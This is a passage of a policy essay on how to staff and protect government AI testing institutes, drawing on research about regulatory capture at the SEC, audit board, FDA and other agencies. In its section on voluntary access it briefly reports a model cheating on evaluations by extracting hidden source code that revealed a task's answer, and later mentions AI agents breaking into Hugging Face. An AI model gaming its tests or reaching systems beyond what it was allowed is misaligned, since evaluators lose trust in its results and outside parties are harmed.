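Who sees an official's work also matters. Few outsiders read a patent decision, but the examiner's name is on the cover page of every letter to the firm, so the firm, which might later offer the examiner a job, knows who made a favorable decision. Officials who bring civil cases work in front of a judge and opposing lawyers. Those lawyers may work for the firms that are hiring, and they would notice a weak effort.

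The number of possible employers should also matter, though none of these studies tests it properly. An official who offends one employer loses a third of the job market if there are only three, but just 1 percent if there are a hundred. The patent examiners' leniency toward neighboring firms suggests that people do consider the whole local job market.

Firms' motives for hiring vary too. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appoint 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after the rules that apply to them tighten substantially, when they most need someone who understands the rules. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality* describes a study of 104 former audit inspectors who took senior jobs at large audit firms, and links hiring them to better audits. Brian Sweet, who brought stolen inspection lists to KPMG,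 was evidently not typical.

### Officials who arrived from industry

Most of the SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements used to work for one of the four largest accounting firms. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, obtained the backgrounds of more than 250 of these accountants and studied over 19,000 reviews. They looked for reviewers whose former employer had audited the company under review. They judged the quality of the reviews using statements that the company later had to correct, which were known to contain errors.

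Teams that included a connected reviewer were about 30% less likely to catch the error. They asked fewer accounting questions and gave way more easily when companies replied. In the version published in 2026, teams with a connected reviewer flagged 16% to 19% of the errors, while other teams flagged 32%, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. This relative gap is larger than 30%, perhaps because the earlier estimate adjusted for other differences between reviews.

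The reviewers had only a weak connection to the companies they inspected, which were clients of their old employer, and they had nothing obvious to gain. Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, attributes the effect to professional identity, which fades as people settle into the agency. The bias is strongest in the first three to five years and smaller among accountants who had worked somewhere else between the accounting firm and the SEC. This looks much more like Kwak's cultural capture than like a bargain.

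The damage came from matching reviewers with their own former firm's clients, which an agency can avoid by changing who reviews what. The finding is therefore not a reason for the SEC to stop hiring from accounting firms. About three-quarters of the reviewers had worked at one of the four firms, so many of the more successful teams must have included people from a firm other than the one whose client they were reviewing.

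An older study by deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. This result is more comforting but less informative, because the study covered only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case and did not look at lawyers who faced their own former firm.

### What this suggests about AI testers

Someone who tests frontier models for a government has wide discretion over one company's product and does much of the work in private. A handful of developers employ most of the people with the same skills. In these respects the job is closer to patent examination than to arguing a case in court, which is a reason to expect some leniency toward developers.

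The opposite prediction is also unusually strong here, because developers pay people to break their models' safeguards. A tester who finds a serious flaw and reports it privately shows a potential employer valuable skill, but insisting on publishing the flaw may hurt the tester's chances of being hired. If career hopes distort an institute's work, they will probably affect what it publishes before they affect what it finds. Nobody has matched AI testers' careers with their findings, and the institutes are so small that a statistical study might not reveal much.

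For now, the nearest thing to evidence about AI is a set of opinions. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, most of them from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked how industry influences American AI policy. Interviewees most often named these channels:

- agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15 interviews);
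- advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings (13);
- influence through academic research (10);
- control over what information officials receive (9);
- the high status of AI executives and engineers (7);
- influence through the media (7).

Some interviewees said the revolving door wasn't yet a major issue in AI policy. Others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, and one thought it might become as large as the defense sector's. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s and thought moves between government and industry were especially likely, because few credible leaders on AI policy have no ties to AI companies. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

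These counts show what well-informed people worried about, not how much any channel changed a policy. A channel that 15 people mention could matter less than one that four mention. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random and interviewed nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also predate the US center's first access agreements, so they provide little evidence about government testers.

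Wei and colleagues mostly recommend building capacity, through more technical expertise in government and civil society and more research money that doesn't come from industry. For the revolving door, they suggest stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, better pay and careers for regulators, and AI training for ethics officials. One interviewee complained that ethics offices often don't know what the various jobs at an AI company involve. Without that knowledge, officials will have trouble deciding which jobs create a conflict of interest.

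### What turnover does to experience

An institute that keeps its technical staff at 100 has to replace 50 of them every year if people stay for two years on average, and 20 if they stay for five. The effect on experience depends on who leaves. If everyone stays for the same length of time, the average staff member is halfway through their stay. If newcomers are as likely to leave as veterans, a few people stay for a long time and raise the average experience.

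| | Two-year average stay | Five-year average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements each year | 50 | 20 |
| Average experience at the institute, equal stays | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Average experience at the institute, random departures | 2 years | 5 years |
| Staff in their first year, equal stays | 50 | 20 |
| Staff in their first year, random departures | 39 | 18 |

Newcomers also take time to become useful. If each one loses the equivalent of six months to training and security vetting, the institute with two-year stays loses 25 person-years of work annually, a quarter of its capacity, while the other loses 10. Over five years, 250 former employees of the first institute also enter the job market, compared with 100 from the second, and all of them know something about how their institute tests models.

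Lucca and colleagues found that about 88% of the people who started in banking regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, as did 64% of those who started two decades later. Both shares are higher than the 55% expected if people left at random after an average of five years, or the 22% expected with an average of two. More educated regulators left sooner, and departures rose in good economic times. Both patterns suggest that institutes hiring highly qualified people during an AI boom may have trouble keeping them.

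Still, an institute would want some turnover. Someone who last trained a frontier model five years ago may know little about how developers do it now, and new recruits bring that knowledge with them. Long familiarity can also make an inspector less curious. Kubic and Toynbee (2023), in *Regulator Continuity and Decision-Making Quality*, found that when the same SEC staff reviewed a company again, they made fewer substantive comments and tended to repeat themselves. The effect was weaker when the company's business had changed, so it may also be weaker for AI models, which change often.

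An institute can get much of this benefit without losing anyone, by moving testers from one developer's models to another's. It can also frequently replace some specialists while keeping the people who design its tests and remember why earlier tests failed. An average stay of four or five years, with a few people staying much longer, seems a better target than two years. The institutes haven't existed long enough to show whether they can reach it.

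### Cooling-off periods for people who leave

Cooling-off rules vary a lot in what they forbid. The American federal rule bars senior officials from contacting their old agency for a year, but not from taking a job in industry. The payroll study shows how easily people can get around a rule that depends on salary. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behavior among congressional staff, who kept their pay just below the level that would have restricted them.

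Better-designed rules do change what officials do after leaving office. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared American states that restricted lobbying by former legislators with states that hadn't yet done so or never did. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year by 64%, and within two years by 57%. They also put off candidates, with each race attracting an average of 0.14 fewer new candidates than the usual 0.92. The loss was greatest among moderates and independents.

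Which people a cooling-off rule deters depends on the later jobs it blocks. *Jumping Without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) found that a cooling-off law in Italy mainly affected candidates with less education. Fisman and colleagues suggest that Italian politicians with few other prospects had relied on jobs in state-owned enterprises and the bureaucracy. AI specialists have excellent prospects elsewhere, so they don't closely resemble either group. But a year away from frontier models would set a researcher back more than a year away from lobbying sets back a politician, because knowledge of the models goes out of date so quickly. A ban on working for developers would probably deter the recruits an institute most wants.

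The benefits of a longer ban on contact look small. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model of officials' choices to estimate the effect of extending the federal ban from one year to two. According to figures published by ProMarket, the longer ban would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Other evidence is mixed. Fisman and colleagues cite one study that found restricting utility regulators had little effect on electricity prices, and another that found limits on officials who issued municipal bonds led to simpler bonds, apparently because underwriters had less influence.

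For an AI institute, a narrow rule seems more sensible. Former testers could join a developer immediately, but for a year or two they could not take part in its dealings with the institute or help it prepare for the institute's tests. That would deter few researchers, since most want to build or study models, not manage government relations. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes a similar case for fitting rules to the agency and the job. It reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American companies had come from government, but only 128 of them were in the same sector as before.

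### Cooling-off periods for people who arrive

In their first year, SEC reviewers had only a 3% chance of working on a company that their former employer audited. The chance rose to 25% in the second year, although bias related to the former employer lasts for several years after that. The research therefore supports stricter rules that keep new testers away from a former employer's models for about three years, and perhaps five.

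Such a rule wouldn't reduce recruits' pay or prospects, so it should deter hardly anyone. But if the institute's testers came in equal numbers from five developers, it would lose a fifth of them when testing any one developer's models, including the people who know those models best. It could still let them explain to colleagues how the company works, provided that someone else ran the tests and judged the results. Recusal won't help a recruit whom politicians distrust simply for having worked at a company, which may be what happened to Collin Burns at the US center.

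### Shares, pay and secondments

None of these studies isolates the effect of making officials sell their shares. The argument for doing so is that a tester shouldn't get richer when a model passes. But the SEC accountants missed errors without any financial stake, so selling shares won't remove the bias that comes from an old professional identity. The rule is also hardest on early employees of successful AI companies, who may have to sell large holdings that are still gaining value. Ian Hogarth accepted that at the UK institute, but others might reasonably decline. For junior testers, it may be enough to keep them off work that affects the companies whose shares they own.

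Higher pay is the only one of these remedies that attracts recruits instead of deterring them. A patent examiner two years into the job earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while examiners with a law degree could start at up to $160,000 in private practice. Tabakovic and Wollmann consider this gap one of the main reasons examiners leave. De Chiara and Schwarz point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023) that some officials accept low public pay because they expect a lucrative job later, so a government that closes off those jobs may have to pay more.

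These studies make it plausible that better-paid officials will be more independent, but they don't test it. Even with its technical allowance, the UK institute pays far less than the AI companies. But the allowance may persuade someone who already likes the work to stay for a fourth or fifth year, when the bias towards a former employer should be fading.

Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to the government for a limited time, bring in current knowledge quickly. They also combine the two risks that the research identifies, because a secondee arrives with a fresh loyalty to the company and already knows it will be the next employer, whereas a patent examiner had to guess. Toynbee cites a New York Times report on Treasury officials who had the same incentive, though they weren't necessarily on loan. They came from large accounting firms, wrote tax rules that benefited those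 firms' clients, and then went back to promotions and higher pay.

A ban on secondments would exclude experts who are willing to help for a year but not to give up their careers. The institute could instead borrow people from universities, or have company secondees build testing tools but not help judge any developer's model. It would also need to keep company secondees from seeing confidential information from their employers' rivals, or those rivals might stop providing it.

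In the model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, closer supervision reduced leniency much more than a longer ban did. Doubling the chance that lenient officials were caught and reprimanded cut leniency by half and the supply of recruits by 4.1%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and leniency in an AI test may be hard to recognize. An institute could look for it by having a second team, with nobody from the developer, repeat a sample of tests from scratch. This is fairly easy while the institute still has access to the AI model, but when access is voluntary, the developer decides how long it lasts.

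## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the table below, the clock starts when the law was passed or, for the AI bodies, when the government announced its decision.

| Body | Time to start work | Main source of staff | How it gets information | Who pays | Who can dismiss the head | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 7 months | AI companies, universities, civil service | Voluntary access | Taxpayers | Its government department | High in cyber and safeguard testing, still growing | Minister changed its remit in 2025 |
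| US center | 9 months to first access agreements | Researchers, some from AI companies | Voluntary access | Congress | Commerce Department or White House | Skilled but very small, and losing people | Officials paused its public reports in 2026 |
| European AI Office | 5 months, but 2½ years to full powers | Commission officials, contract specialists | Legal demand since August 2026 | EU budget | European Commission | Short of technical staff | No known interference, but politicians decide on fines |
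| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 3 months | Its predecessor's regulatory staff | Licensing, inspectors on site | Mostly licensees' fees | President | Improved after 1979, lost many experts from 2025 | President dismissed a commissioner in 2025 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 4 months | Its predecessor's staff | Manufacturers' evidence, mostly checked by their own employees | Aviation taxes, general revenue | President | Missed the MCAS redesign | Managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists |
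| National Transportation Safety Board | About 6 months | Older board's accident investigators | Companies' help, backed by subpoena | Congress | President | Respected but overstretched | Often criticizes government; president dismissed a member in 2025 |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | 5 months | Large audit firms, SEC | Compulsory inspection | Levy on listed companies and brokers | SEC | Found many poor audits | Staff leaked plans to KPMG; SEC often replaces members |
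| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 12 months | Older bank regulators, varied recruits | Compulsory examinations, public complaints | Federal Reserve | President | Strong early, mostly idle since 2025 | Acting directors stopped its work |

### Speed and later competence

Of the eight cases, the audit board is the strongest evidence against the claim that a quick start harms later competence. It was inspecting the biggest accounting firms within six months of opening, and twelve years later its inspectors were still strict enough for KPMG to want stolen lists of their inspection targets. The UK institute started almost as quickly and has also become more skilled, though over a much shorter period.

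Comparing the opening dates is a little misleading, because the nuclear, aviation and accident agencies took over offices that were already running, while the AI bodies and the audit board had to find most of their experts themselves. Of these, the European AI Office best fits the claim that building quickly leaves an institution short of expertise, since it opened within months and still lacked specialists two years later. But the Commission's pay scales, nationality rules and slow procedures explain the shortage better than haste does, because opening a year later wouldn't have changed any of them.

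The British and American institutes seem to have lost more in legal protection than in skill by being set up quickly. Ministers and officials could act within months because they didn't wait for a statute. The audit board and the consumer bureau were set up quickly by statute, but only because a financial scandal or crisis had already pushed Congress to legislate.

### The Food and Drug Administration as a slow comparison

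The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, took more than half a century to acquire its core powers. Harvey Wiley became the Agriculture Department's chief chemist in 1883 and spent the next two decades investigating adulterated food. From 1902 he fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906 and put Wiley's chemists in charge of enforcing it.

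The experts therefore came long before the law, but the law was weak. It punished adulteration and false labels but did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, includes it among early regulations that failed to prevent the harm they were meant to stop. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

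Frances Kelsey's first assignment at the FDA, in 1960, was to review an application for thalidomide. She kept asking for better evidence until reports from abroad showed that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that a drug works. It also ended a rule under which an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time.

It is hard to argue from this history that slowness made the agency competent. Wiley's chemists were capable decades before they had adequate powers, and people died in the meantime. Kelsey was new to the job, and her main advantage was that the company couldn't sell the drug until it had satisfied her. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that requiring approval also made companies do research they hadn't done before, so the law increased the information available to regulators.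 An institute that tests only when companies invite it gets much less of this benefit.

By the 1990s, the main complaint about the FDA was that its drug reviews took too long. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards drug review and the FDA commits to deadlines. According to the agency's recent figures, the fees now fund about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The AI Now Institute accepts that this keeps reviews adequately funded, but objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies paying the fees, which could give those companies leverage.

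GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.1% in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after, a difference small enough to be chance. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter's team was right, the most likely cause is hurry, since a wish to please the companies would have affected drugs approved at any time. An AI institute that promised developers a verdict within 30 days could have the same problem even if it took no money from them.

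### Industry staff and capture

The audit board also gives the least support to the claim that hiring from industry leads to capture. Many of its inspectors came from the big firms, yet they weren't lenient with KPMG. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, investigators found a promotional outlook among people who had come from another government agency. Hiring from industry is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for capture.

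A narrower claim survives. The research on SEC accountants supports keeping recruits away from work connected with their own former employers.

At the US center, the harm from an industry background may instead have come from how politicians reacted to it. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Collin Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, though the Commerce Department gives a different account.

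### Does voluntary access silence the tester?

The UK institute is the strongest counterexample to this claim. It needs permission to test models, yet it has reported safety gaps in every leading model it has examined. METR, a private American non-profit that tests AI models, is another counterexample. It needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It still reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). For example, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer to a task.

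Legal access doesn't guarantee openness either, as the MCAS redesign showed.

The claim fits the US center better, since it kept most of its evaluations private even before officials told it to pause. Its agreements with developers may have required this, or the center may have been cautious, and outsiders can't tell which. An institute that relies on voluntary access can clearly still produce unwelcome findings, but the arrangement may keep much of the evidence private.

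METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of such partial silence. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose these redactions, so readers at least know they can't check much of the reasoning.

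### Voluntary access as a repeated bargain

A developer that opens a model to an institute gets free, skilled testing, some credit for acting responsibly, and an argument against compulsory testing. The institute gets findings it couldn't obtain otherwise and time to warn ministers. Both expect to deal with each other again in a few months, so each has a reason to behave well now.

The developer will be tempted to withdraw when it expects the next test to do it more damage than withdrawing would. Damage from the test could include delay, leaked secrets and bad publicity. If it withdraws, the developer loses the value of continued cooperation and also suffers whatever harm comes from refusing the test.

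D is probably highest just before an important release, which is also when the public most needs the test. V falls if legislation becomes less likely, because there is less to gain from appearing cooperative. It may also fall if a rival stays out and suffers no harm. R is close to zero if nobody hears about the refusal.

The institute makes a similar calculation about publishing. In an invented example, it expects to test ten more models from one developer and thinks a harsh report carries a 20% chance of losing access to all of them. Publishing the report would then mean two fewer tests on average. A cautious director might soften the wording to avoid that loss even if the developer had never complained, so the absence of threats is poor evidence that a tester feels free to publish harsh findings.

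Making refusals public would increase R. In the example, if publicity cut the chance of losing access to 5%, the expected loss from a harsh report would fall from two tests to half a test. A little evidence suggests that publicity works. After the press reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold models from the UK institute, the administration dropped the request within weeks, though Britain had presumably also objected in private.

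Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how such publicity might work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI decides what Transluce may see and approves its staff, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. A government institute could report the same for every major model. Automatic publication would be better, because an institute that could choose whether to name a developer would still have the same reason to keep quiet. Some developers might refuse to join on those terms, particularly if they hadn't yet given the institute anything.

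Under a law that compels access, a company that refuses faces a fine or the loss of its license instead of embarrassment. An institute can also publish a harsh report without putting its next test at risk. Even the imminent prospect of compulsory inspection can be enough to secure access, as it was with the audit firms in 2003.

Even with legal powers, an institute would still depend partly on companies' cooperation. A company can obey a legal demand while volunteering nothing, and a tester who doesn't know what to ask for may learn less than one whom the company's engineers want to help. The nuclear regulator, despite its powers, still accepted secrecy in exchange for the industry institute's reports. Legal powers are most useful for getting access to the model and a reasonable time to test it, because it is much harder to require a company's staff to speak candidly.

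### The OpenAI dismissals and METR

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much outside testers depend on people inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact there. METR published its report in late August. By the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

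OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR.

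The researchers give a different account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him in conversation, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

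Neither side has published enough to decide between these accounts. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets and still be unable to explain them without revealing more. But an employee who sees METR's contact walked out of the building may become cautious with outsiders, whatever the reason was. The researchers said colleagues were already afraid to speak up. If so, METR could lose useful information even if OpenAI doesn't withdraw any formal access.

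The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors, with Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes plans for METR to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and to set its own priorities within agreed limits.

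Access is nonetheless narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work inside the company for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. Critics also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and said it expects to deepen the relationships. Nothing published so far connects these limits with the dismissals, and a company might well restrict outsiders' conversations in a first trial anyway.

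Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better on publication than on conversations with employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The UK institute's agreements with developers could usefully include a similar right, if they don't already.

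### Industry, politicians and the visible damage

At the FAA, the visible damage to independence came from closeness to industry. Managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor without political instruction. The audit board's worst episode, the KPMG leak, also came from industry, although the SEC's habit of replacing the board has since become a political threat to its independence.

Politicians did most of the visible damage at the US center and the consumer bureau. Fortune (2025) reported that the center was already short of leaders in February 2025, because its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure and its parent agency had no permanent head. At the UK institute, the known interference came from a British minister, who changed its remit, and the White House, which briefly interrupted its access.

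The nuclear regulator has had both problems at different times. Before Three Mile Island it was too concerned with helping a young industry, and since 2025 the larger threat has come from the president. The accident board is harder to classify. Both Boeing and President Trump have caused it trouble, but it has continued to criticize companies and the government. At the European AI Office, slow hiring has so far done more harm than either threat.

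Political interference is easier to detect than deference to industry, so this count doesn't show that politicians are the greater danger. A dismissal gets reported and may lead to a lawsuit, but an inspector's decision to drop an awkward question leaves no record. The FAA's deference to Boeing became well documented only because two planes crashed and Congress investigated for 18 months. Nobody has investigated an AI institute in that way.

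The Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter has made it harder to use US law to protect agencies from political interference. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the ruling will reach most commissions that enforce laws, issue binding rules or bring cases against private parties. The leaders of an institute that only tests models and publishes results could argue, as Alvin Brown of the accident board still can, that they exercise little of the president's power. Giving the institute power to compel developers to provide access would strengthen its position against them, but it would probably weaken that argument and could make the institute's leaders easier for the president to remove.

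Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, as the accident board's statute already does, or a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the minority party. If an AI institute had such a board, Congress could require that majority to withhold a finished report. This would slow down a president who wanted to suppress a report, but wouldn't stop one who was prepared to replace enough members.

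### Where the comparison is weak

AI changes much faster than aircraft or reactors. A nuclear inspector can spend years at one plant, while an AI tester may have to learn a new model every few months. Long service is therefore less valuable than the older agencies' experience suggests, and writing detailed tests into law is riskier.

Expertise is also scarcer in frontier AI than in auditing. Many thousands of people have audited a large American company, and plenty of them have left the four firms that dominate that work. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model, although the two industries look equally concentrated. An AI institute therefore has less choice about whom to hire, and its staff have fewer places to go next, so it may not do as well with industry recruits as the audit board did.

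All five older agencies are American. Much of the recent damage to them came from presidential dismissals and Supreme Court decisions about the president's power, which have no close equivalent in Britain or the EU. British ministers have other ways to control a body inside their own department, as the UK institute's change of remit showed. Older regulators in Britain, France or Japan might give a better idea of how much ministerial control matters.

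The AI institutes' record is also very short. Three years after opening, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still more than a year from the Three Mile Island accident, the audit board was nine years from the KPMG leak, and the consumer bureau was still growing under a president who supported it.
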